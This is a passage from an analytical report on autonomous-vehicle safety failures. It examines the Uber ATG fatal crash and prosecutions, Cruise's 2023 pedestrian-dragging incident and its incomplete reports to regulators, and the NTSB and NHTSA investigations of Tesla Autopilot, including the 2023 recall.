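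The NTSB based its finding on what an attentive driver could have done. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg had just entered the left lane. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. Because a driver might have noticed her earlier, in the bend, the NTSB put the time available at two to four seconds. Green doubts that every normal driver would have managed it. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article published online by the Arizona State Law Journal, also questions whether it is reasonable to expect anybody to respond instantly. The car's alert came too late to be useful, but Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for one.

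The NTSB's calculation shows that an attentive safety driver would probably have saved Herzberg. Volvo's emergency braking would probably have saved her too, and a second person in the car might have. Uber decided against both, so the calculation doesn't establish that the driver's inattention was the main cause.

Green's claim that Vasquez's behaviour was inevitable goes too far. Anyone's mind will wander after enough uneventful miles, but streaming a show for the whole trip is a choice. Some of her former colleagues saw it that way. Beltran, whose own offence was a single photograph, told Wired that Vasquez's lapse was much more serious. Uber ATG's checks were too rare to show how unusual her behaviour was.

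The company's part in the crash matters more than the driver's for preventing another. Punishing one driver would have left hundreds of others working under the same conditions, whereas putting a second operator in each car or checking video weekly would have affected all of them. The NTSB evidently agreed, since it addressed none of its recommendations to drivers. Its chairman at the time, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority.

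People outside the NTSB tended to take "probable cause" to mean blame. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), an Associated Press story published by Newsday, reported that the board had found Vasquez's failure to be the "main cause".

### The prosecutions

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). Sheila Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote on 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, so her decision reveals little about how she judged the company's conduct.

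Polk made no decision about Vasquez and returned the case to Maricopa County, since clearing Uber had removed the conflict of interest. She thought the collision video probably did not show accurately what had happened, and she advised the police to have an expert analyse it to establish what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

In August 2020, a Maricopa grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. According to Wired, she faced four to eight years in prison. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that safe-streets advocates objected because prosecutors had not also charged her employer, the carmaker and the designers of the road. A technical programme manager at Uber ATG had already phoned the detective on the case to warn that Vasquez might take too much of the blame, and that Uber had ignored risks in its hurry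 to put cars on the road.

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour once she completed probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that a crash was bound to happen once Uber put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

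The plea left unsettled what Vasquez was looking at before the crash. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she read messages on a work phone on her knee, in a program that Uber employees used. If so, a work tool distracted her, and Uber bears more of the responsibility. But in 2018 she had told NTSB investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the dashboard tablet. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. The change in her account makes the lawyers' version less credible, though no trial tested it.

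Uber's conduct never went before a jury. The company settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and later with her parents and son. When the daughter sued Arizona for negligence, the state argued that Uber was liable for its employee's actions, but the case was dismissed.

### What Uber rebuilt, and what became of ATG

After the crash, Uber ATG reviewed its own safety practices and commissioned an outside review. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car, and the one in the driver's seat no longer had to do the logging. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor, who watched the video. The company also limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, had them sign the phone policy individually, and gave the NTSB records of regular drug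 tests.

After the crash, Uber set up a safety department under an experienced safety manager and moved training and operational safety into it. These teams no longer answered to the people who developed and tested the cars. Any employee could now report a concern and request a halt to testing. Miller had proposed going further and letting a driver ground the fleet without anyone's approval.

The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but it formally concluded only that Uber ATG had begun to address its deficiencies. That caution was justified, because the evidence didn't show how the new system would have held up under the workload of 2017. Much of that evidence came from the company's own documents and briefings, and Uber ATG was then testing on a single one-mile loop, where a few supervisors could watch everyone closely.

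Uber ATG closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and laid off nearly 300 people there, but some employees told Wired they were surprised that no leader lost a job over the crash. In April 2019, SoftBank, Toyota and the parts maker Denso invested $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. In August 2020, Uber filed an updated safety assessment with NHTSA and promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

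Uber ATG had told the NTSB that its safety management system would be fully in place by 2024. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

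## How did Cruise come to leave the dragging out of its crash report?

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody in it ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging by about 7 a.m. the next day. Cruise left the dragging out of the crash report it sent NHTSA that afternoon, and out of the follow-up a week later.

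Most of what outsiders know about those days comes from two firms that Cruise hired. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for both Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, looked for the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to the CPUC, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Neither firm examined Cruise's safety processes or culture as a whole, as the NTSB had done at Uber ATG.

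### Why the car moved again

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars set off, and a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her for 1.7 seconds and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

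Exponent traced the dragging to how the software determined which side of the car had been in a collision, which was based on the object's last tracked position. Just before impact, the lidar detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car rather than in front of it. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision like this one, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision.

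The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed where it was despite the first mistake.

The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then began its pullover manoeuvre and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, while a side camera filmed her feet and lower legs. It stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to stop.

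Exponent found no broken sensor and no hardware or software fault that could have contributed, which means the design itself was inadequate. On 2 November, Cruise filed a recall of 950 automated driving systems. It told NHTSA that a software update would have kept the car stationary.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, pieced together evidence from the two reports and was much harder on the design. The software treated any unidentified object that it hit as a possible person, yet Cruise had built the car so that it could then move off without human approval. Remote operators in Arizona had connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

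*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise may have let the robotaxi move after the crash without waiting for a remote operator because of complaints about stalled robotaxis blocking traffic. This is a guess, since the unredacted parts of Exponent's report give no such reason, but San Francisco officials had been complaining about this for months. A car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but waiting a few seconds for a remote operator would have added very little to it.

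Former staff disagree about how ready the cars were. *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews, 2024) cites one who said the cars could not see objects too close to the ground, and that colleagues joked about a robotaxi running over the mayor's cat. Another said Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before their commercial launch in 2022.

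### Could it have avoided hitting her?

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. The robotaxi sent the braking command about half a second later. Koopman acknowledges that a real system needs some time to react, but thinks even slightly earlier braking would have reduced her injuries.

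The car's cameras had recorded an earlier cue, the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. If the software had treated that as a reason to brake, it would have had about 2.1 seconds to react (author's arithmetic). Exponent wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even then, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure. The software did not consider that the Nissan and the pedestrian might collide, even though the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision.

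Koopman also objects that, before anyone was hurt, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care, and to slow down or take other action as necessary. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less room for anything unexpected.

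Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, since people need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and about another second to brake. That seems right, but a human driver is an odd standard for a company whose stated mission was to make cars "better than human". The comparison also doesn't excuse the dragging, because Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

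### Fighting the wrong headline

Cruise had reason to correct early accounts of the first collision. San Francisco police concluded that the Nissan's driver was most at fault, but the fire department's statement that night described a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle and didn't mention the Nissan. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi. Prashanthi Raman, Cruise's vice president of global government affairs, said executives felt "under siege". Cruise had called some 200 people into an online "war room" to establish what had happened, but according to Quinn Emanuel, the group soon concentrated almost entirely on correcting the press coverage.

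At 1:06 a.m. the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, sent colleagues a four-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but did not show the robotaxi. Interviewees said Vogt wanted to establish the Nissan's role and avoid showing the woman's injuries. David Estrada, who ran government affairs, wanted to open the briefings for regulators with this clip and then show the whole scene. Raman and another colleague argued for showing the longest video they had at the time, which included the robotaxi's impact.

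The four-second video and a statement drafted for reporters are weaker evidence of a cover-up than they look. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise showed the video to any regulator, and the people discussing it at 1 a.m. apparently did not know about the dragging. Cruise's communications staff apparently did not know either when they drafted the statement at 12:16 a.m., which said that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the pedestrian.

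Some people working for Cruise probably knew more. A contractor at the scene took over 100 photos and videos and saw blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car. Somebody told him to bring his phone to a Cruise facility instead of posting the images in the usual Slack channel. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. One remote operator later recalled that you could "see and hear the bumps", and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. The operators' recollections come from a Cruise employee's interview notes, made more than a week after the crash. When Quinn Emanuel approached them, one declined an interview and the other did not reply.

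The notes don't quite establish Koopman's conclusion that the remote operators knew about the dragging almost at once, because the operators could have seen the car pull over without realising that somebody was underneath it. But the notes do show that Cruise had witnesses it could have asked that night. One agent who had been in the control room told Mathews that nobody from Cruise ever got in touch about the crash.

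### From 3:45 a.m. to breakfast

Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out what had happened from data held at the remote assistance centre. At 3:45 a.m. he posted his finding in the war room's Slack channel, which included 77 employees. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the vehicle while it continued to move, Wood replied, "I believe so."

Better evidence was already available. The car's full 45-second video, from nine cameras, had finished processing at 2:14 a.m. But Cruise's system alerted staff only when it had processed all of the car's data, so nobody received a link until 6:28.

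By then the crisis management team was discussing the dragging at its 6 a.m. meeting. At 6:25, Gil West, the chief operating officer, messaged six other senior leaders about it, including Vogt. The senior leadership team discussed it at a 6:45 meeting. Together, the two meetings had 109 individual attendees, plus staff in five conference rooms.

The leaders then chose not to correct what Cruise had told the press. According to one interviewee, they thought Cruise would lose credibility by editing an agreed statement. That morning, an employee wrote that the leadership was leaning towards not sharing the full video "unless we're backed into a corner".

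Communications staff kept showing reporters a 21-second video that stopped at the moment of impact. They also kept giving them the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, and several outlets published it. When a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging on 5 October, Cruise decided not to respond. It kept the "complete stop" line in its notes for reporters until a lawyer objected on 13 October.

Aaron McLear, the head of communications, argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". That might justify saying nothing, but Cruise gave the press a false statement. Quinn Emanuel found that senior communications staff knew by then that the car had moved again, so there is little doubt that Cruise knowingly misled at least the press.

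### Five briefings, one working video

Cruise prepared to be more open with regulators. Before the call with NHTSA, six employees agreed to show the full video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball". According to notes from that meeting, Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, thought the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly" and that Cruise would need to explain it. The team prepared an answer about the movement, but planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for NHTSA's questions.

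| Audience on 3 October | What the officials saw | Discussion of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. (Quinn Emanuel gives both times) | The full video, twice, over a poor connection | None, though Raman thought the mayor's adviser noticed the car move again |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | A video that kept freezing or going blank | None |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed; probably the full video, with glitches | None |
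| CPUC analyst, by phone, about 12:30 p.m. | Nothing; a Cruise employee recalls offering the video, and the analyst denies it | None |
| City transport agency, police and fire department, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, repeatedly, without glitches | Officials asked about it and Cruise confirmed it |

Wood played the video at all four meetings where Cruise showed one. For the NHTSA call, he used a home computer with a bad connection. He paused the video at the impact to take questions and, according to at least two interviewees, never restarted it. Nobody else on the call described the part that NHTSA had missed. Afterwards, Cruise's team marked the question about the second movement as "not discussed" in its talking points.

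The NHTSA call may even have left the false impression that the car had not dragged the pedestrian the night before. Either Wood or an official (accounts differ) remarked that the last thing you would want is to move with a pedestrian underneath. The remark was probably about the rescue, when firefighters needed the car to stay still, but nobody from Cruise corrected the impression.

It is harder to establish what Cruise showed the DMV. DMV officials maintain that the video they saw ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise staff present recalled showing the full version, but one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of Wood's computer did not resolve the disagreement. A later exchange favours Cruise's account. When Cruise presented a different, six-camera video on 13 October, a DMV official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera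 view.

The 3:30 p.m. meeting suggests both sides may be partly right. Once the video played properly, city officials quickly asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. Two of the four Cruise employees there had never seen the full video, and one of those two compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". If the second movement was that obvious, the DMV officials probably did not see it clearly. Some of them may also have looked away, as several Cruise interviewees recalled.

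The officials' silence pleased some people at Cruise. One interviewee heard that an employee at the DMV meeting said afterwards that they had "dodged a bullet". This account is second-hand, but others describe a similar mood.

Cruise could easily have corrected the record that same day. At 12:05 and 12:40 p.m., engineers showed the crisis team and senior leaders a detailed chart of the car's movements. They also asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix. Vogt and West decided the data did not justify grounding the fleet, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Nobody phoned NHTSA or the DMV to describe the dragging, and by evening Cruise had closed the war room.

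Quinn Emanuel blamed much of this on disorganisation. Different people attended each briefing, nobody was in charge of the whole response, and the chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, claimed that he went into the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. He had more reason than most to find out, because the DMV's director was at Cruise's offices that day for a visit originally arranged to discuss expanding the fleet.

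### The three written reports

At the time, the Standing General Order required a report within one day of such a crash and an update on the tenth day. On the form, companies were to describe in writing the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

Cruise left the drafting to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. At 11:30 a.m. on 3 October he sent a draft to Fenrick, to the communications director, Erik Moser, and to his own supervisor, the lawyer Andrew Rubenstein. Company policy required Fenrick and Moser to approve it. The reviewers changed some of the wording, including replacing "launching" with "deflecting" to describe how the Nissan sent the pedestrian in front of the robotaxi. Nobody raised the robotaxi's second movement, in which it dragged her. The paralegal filed the report at 2:37 p.m.

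Quinn Emanuel stressed that the lawyers gave the paralegal little oversight, but Koopman points out that the firm's own evidence includes messages in which Fenrick and Moser approved the draft. Fenrick approved it even though she had identified the second movement as the biggest issue that same morning. She may have read it in a hurry, because it arrived just as the DMV briefing began and she was on the call, but three hours passed before the paralegal filed it. It is also odd that the policy, as far as Quinn Emanuel describes it, required the head of a press team to approve a federal safety report but didn't require an engineer to.

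Some Cruise staff told Quinn Emanuel they believed the form covered only the collision. After the DMV suspended Cruise, Rubenstein drafted a similar explanation for an all-staff meeting, saying that the report's purpose was to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. Fenrick approved that too, though Cruise never used it. The explanation is hard to accept because the form explicitly asked for post-crash details.

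The ten-day report omitted the dragging for more ordinary reasons. The paralegal asked colleagues on Slack whether there were any updates on the incident, and in particular on the pedestrian. An employee who dealt with the police replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, checked the incident database and reported that there were no updates. Nobody reviewed his work, because Cruise required approval only if he decided something had changed. Forbes had published a city politician's account of the dragging several days earlier.

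The third report was accurate because GM intervened. After speaking to GM, Bleich asked to see the first report and told staff to include the second movement. Rubenstein thought this unnecessary, since Cruise was about to describe it in the recall notice. GM pressed again, and on 3 November, a month after the crash, Cruise reported that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary".

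By that time the regulators had found out for themselves. NHTSA had received the full video at 1:40 p.m. on 3 October, and told Cruise ten days later that the dragging worried its staff. In talking points prepared for that conversation, Cruise described itself as "a little confused" about why NHTSA was opening an investigation. The DMV learned of the car's second movement from another agency and got a copy of the video on 13 October. At a meeting three days later, a DMV official accused Cruise of misleading the department. A Highway Patrol official told Raman that his colleagues felt "punked".

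### Did Cruise intend to mislead its regulators?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that anyone set out to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave the full video to NHTSA within hours and showed it to three city agencies that could have told anyone, which nobody planning to hide the dragging from another regulator would do. The firm also found that Cruise's team had expected questions about the car's second movement and prepared for them.

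The firm was working for Cruise and GM, however, and it interviewed no regulators. Koopman recommends assuming that both hired firms presented the most favourable picture they could. As an example, he cites Quinn Emanuel's statement that it knew of no other Cruise "employee" who had seen the remote assistance data before Wood did. The remote operators were contractors, so the statement doesn't cover them, but a reader could easily take it to mean that nobody had seen the data before Wood. Still, most of the damaging evidence against Cruise comes from Quinn Emanuel's report, including the "biggest issue" note and the "dodged a bullet" remark.

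Federal prosecutors reached a different result in November 2024, when Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government holds off on pursuing the charge as long as the company meets the agreement's conditions.

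An admission like this is stronger evidence than a hired firm's opinion, but Cruise was negotiating to avoid a trial and had a strong reason to accept the prosecutors' wording. The word "influence" also covers much more than hiding evidence. And because the admission concerns the company, it does not establish what any particular employee intended.

The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Prosecutors accepted that Cruise employees had tried to show NHTSA the dragging on video and had sent the recording the same day. Their charge was about the written report, where Quinn Emanuel's defence is weakest. The report required Cruise to point out the dragging rather than leave NHTSA to spot it in a video. On this evidence, Cruise avoided describing the dragging in its own words in the briefings, two written reports and its dealings with the press, but it did not try to keep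 the footage from NHTSA.

Cruise may have had a habit of leaving details out of its crash reports. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), Cruise reviewed its earlier reports under the Standing General Order after the crash and added details about the automated system or the incident to four of them. All four were about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA doesn't say how many reports Cruise checked, so four could be a large share or a small one. But NHTSA also required Cruise to plan for "objective reporting" that describes what the automated system did, which suggests that the agency saw a problem beyond this one report.

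### What it cost

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits |
| CPUC | Proposed settlement, 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million, and two years of closer oversight |
| Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000, and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The suspension did Cruise the most harm. The DMV gave two grounds for it: the car's behaviour raised safety concerns, and Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover manoeuvre. Koopman thinks the department was reacting more to feeling duped than to the crash itself. The timing supports him, since the DMV knew on 3 October that a robotaxi had run over a pedestrian and let Cruise keep operating for three more weeks. But the pullover was the most dangerous thing the car did, so learning of it late gave the DMV a new safety reason to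 act as well as a grievance.

The suspension took effect immediately, on 24 October, and Cruise could then test in California only with safety drivers. Three days later, Cruise told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless operations in all its markets. Vogt resigned in November, and his co-founder Dan Kan left a day later. By January 2024, 11 employees with some involvement in the regulatory briefings had gone, and Cruise had cut 24 percent of its workforce. Mathews reported that Cruise also settled with the injured woman for $8 million to $12 million. That is roughly four to six times the combined fines in the table (author's arithmetic).

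The fines could have been larger, but the U.S. Attorney's Office said it had taken account of Cruise's cooperation, its decision to publish the internal investigation, and the departure of the employees it held responsible. Courthouse News called the punishment relatively light. Besides imposing a $1.5 million penalty, NHTSA's order required Cruise to report every 90 days on where its cars were driving, any significant software changes, known traffic violations, and the measures it used to decide whether to expand or cut back.

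By then Cruise was trying to return and had begun to restart testing in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). GM ended the attempt in December 2024, less than a month after the agreement with prosecutors, when it announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and use Cruise's technology for driver assistance in its own cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM had already invested more than $10 billion in Cruise, which had spent over a year without a driverless service.

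## What did investigators find at Tesla, and how did Tesla respond?

Investigators have studied Tesla for longer than they studied Uber ATG or Cruise, but they have learned less about how the company works. The NTSB examined four Autopilot crashes between 2016 and 2019, and NHTSA has reviewed hundreds more. Both agencies concentrated on the car, its warnings and the driver. No official report describes who was responsible for safety at Tesla or how managers treated employees who raised concerns, the way the NTSB's Tempe report did for Uber.

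Claims about Tesla's safety culture therefore rest on how it treated regulators and customers, evidence from lawsuits, and accounts from former staff, so it is hard to say why Tesla made its choices. But the evidence about what happened on the road is better for Tesla than for Uber or Cruise, because NHTSA could look for patterns across many crashes.

### Four Autopilot crashes

| Crash | What happened | What the NTSB faulted, besides the driver's inattention |
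|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | A Model S hit the side of a truck crossing the highway, and its driver died | Autopilot's design, which allowed long inattention and use on unsuitable roads; the truck driver's failure to give way |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | A Model S hit a fire engine parked in a freeway lane; nobody was hurt | Autopilot's design, which let the driver disengage from driving |
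| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | A Model X steered into a barrier, and its driver died | Autopilot's limitations and its weak monitoring of the driver |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | A Model 3 hit the side of a truck crossing the highway, and its driver died | Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot worked; the truck driver's failure to give way |

In all four crashes, the driver relied too heavily on Autopilot, and Autopilot did too little to prevent this. At the time, it tracked a driver's engagement mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel. This was a poor measure of attention, because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone.

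Using Autopilot on a road it was not designed for was a factor only in the two Florida crashes, which happened on highways that other traffic could cross. Tesla's instructions warned drivers about such roads, but the car let them turn the system on anyway. Fortune (2017) reported that after the Williston crash, the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, complained that "system safeguards were lacking". The two California crashes happened on freeways, which Autopilot was designed for, so restricting it to such roads would not have prevented them.

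The Delray Beach crash is the hardest of the four for Tesla to explain because it was so similar to the Williston crash nearly three years earlier. In both, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck crossing its path.

### What happened in Mountain View

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving south on US Highway 101 on the morning of 23 March 2018. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, as his Model X approached a left exit, Autopilot steered it out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and the exit lane, where a concrete barrier begins. The car hit the end of the barrier at about 71 mph. Witnesses pulled Huang out before fire engulfed the car, but he died in hospital.

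The NTSB attributed the crash to a steering error caused by Autopilot's limitations and to Huang's failure to respond, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement as a contributing factor because this had facilitated his complacency.

Fortune (2020) reported that Huang's car had previously veered towards the same barrier, yet he used Autopilot there again. This strengthens the case that he was careless, but it also means the steering error was repeatable, at a place many Teslas passed every day.

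California was partly responsible for how badly he was hurt. A metal cushion at the end of the barrier should have absorbed much of the impact, but an earlier crash had wrecked it. The highway patrol had not reported the damage, and the state's transportation department was slow to make such repairs.

The NTSB issued nine new recommendations and repeated seven older ones, according to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine. The new ones went to OSHA (the federal workplace-safety agency), NHTSA, SAE, Apple and other makers of phones and portable devices. None went to Tesla, which still had not answered the NTSB's recommendations from 2017.

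### Why Tesla left the Mountain View investigation

The NTSB often lets a manufacturer join an investigation as a "party". The company contributes its engineers and data, and agrees not to publish findings before the NTSB has checked them. Tesla was a party to the Mountain View investigation for less than three weeks.

A week after the crash, Tesla published some of the car's data. It said that Huang had received several visual warnings and one audible warning to hold the wheel earlier in the drive, and that the car had not detected his hands on it in the six seconds before the crash. Both statements were true, but the NTSB later added in its preliminary report that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash, so they had nothing to do with the barrier. Many readers of Tesla's statement would have assumed Huang had ignored an alarm shortly before he died.

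On 12 April 2018 the NTSB wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to remove the company as a party to its investigation. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* says the board did so because Tesla had broken the party agreement by releasing information before the board had vetted and confirmed it. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. It objected that the agreement stopped it from telling the public about Autopilot's safety, and accused the board of caring more about headlines than safety.

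Tesla's objection would be more convincing if it had published something drivers urgently needed to know, such as that Autopilot could follow the wrong lane line at a split in the road. Instead, it mostly published information about Huang's conduct. The missing 15 minutes also show why the NTSB has the rule. As with Cruise's statement to the press, the public had to rely on a summary from the company, which had the full data.

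### The recommendations Tesla did not answer

After Williston, the NTSB made two recommendations to six manufacturers that sold similar systems: Tesla, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen and Volvo. It asked them to:

- build in safeguards that limit the system to the conditions for which it was designed
- find better ways to sense how engaged the driver is, and alert the driver when engagement is lacking.

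Tesla said in 2017 that it would evaluate the recommendations, but Fortune (2019) reported that the company had never responded. The NTSB had classified the recommendation to the other manufacturers as "Open-Acceptable", meaning it was satisfied with their answers although the work was unfinished. It listed Tesla's as "Open-Awaiting Response".

At the Mountain View hearing in February 2020, Sumwalt said Tesla had not replied in 881 days. In October 2021 his successor, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Musk that the NTSB still had no official response.

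Tesla could have rejected the recommendations, arguing that limiting Autopilot to certain roads would deprive drivers of a useful aid or that its warnings were good enough. Instead, it did not tell the NTSB what it had decided or why. That silence is better evidence about its culture than a refusal would have been, because a company with a working safety management system would normally record an investigator's recommendation, assign it to somebody and write down a decision. Tesla may have done all that internally, and it did change Autopilot's warnings over these years.

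### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after several Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. It reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be on, and published its results in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

The agency set aside slightly more than half of them.

| Result of the review | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
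|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off automatic steering, apparently without realising | 111 | 0 |
| Full Self-Driving (beta version) in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully engaged, or crash unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

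NHTSA counted only the 467 crashes in the first three rows against Autopilot. Critics who attribute all 29 fatal crashes to Autopilot overstate the agency's findings.

The 211 frontal crashes provide the most evidence about driver attention. For 109 of them, NHTSA had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, including 19 where it was visible for ten seconds or more. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

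In July 2023, for example, a Model Y on a rural highway with cross traffic in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, killing one person. The crash came seven years after the one in Williston and four years after the one in Delray Beach.

NHTSA's review shows that drivers crashed while satisfying Tesla's own test of engagement, so the test passed people who were not watching the road. The figures do not show how often Autopilot crashes, or whether the same drivers would have crashed less without it. NHTSA looked only at crashes, so drivers who noticed a hazard and braked in time were not in the sample.

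NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". Autopilot combined a weak check on driver engagement with unusually broad control of the car. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted, and it switched off automatic steering if the driver persisted. The rival systems that NHTSA tested let drivers steer and then resumed by themselves, which makes it easier for drivers to stay involved.

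NHTSA said it had not relied on a simple comparison of crash rates, which could be unfair to Tesla because its cars report many crashes automatically, while most rivals wait for customers to complain. The agency said it had also judged the crashes by what happened in them, such as how long the hazard had been visible.

### The recall and the test of the remedy

On 12 December 2023, after several conversations with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars it had equipped with Autopilot in the United States. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla used milder language in its recall notice, but accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

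Tesla responded with an over-the-air software update that strengthened the warnings. The update had reached 2,007,492 cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is nearly 99 percent of the recalled cars (author's arithmetic). Recalls that require a visit to a garage rarely reach that rate.

On the day NHTSA closed the original investigation, it opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. It also reports that when NHTSA tested cars with the driver-monitoring camera covered, the agency could not identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

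The 20 crashes alone are weak evidence that the remedy was inadequate, since even a good one would not prevent every crash among two million cars. The camera test is stronger evidence, because an owner who wants to ignore the road can cover a camera in seconds, and the recall was supposed to prevent that kind of misuse.

Koopman, who also criticised Cruise's design, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with. The result is consistent with that explanation, but also with Tesla having tested its fix badly. NHTSA asked Tesla how it had used evidence about human behaviour in developing the fix, and the answer would help distinguish between the two explanations.

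### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can steer through city streets and obey traffic lights. Tesla now sells it as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and it is still a Level 2 system despite its name.

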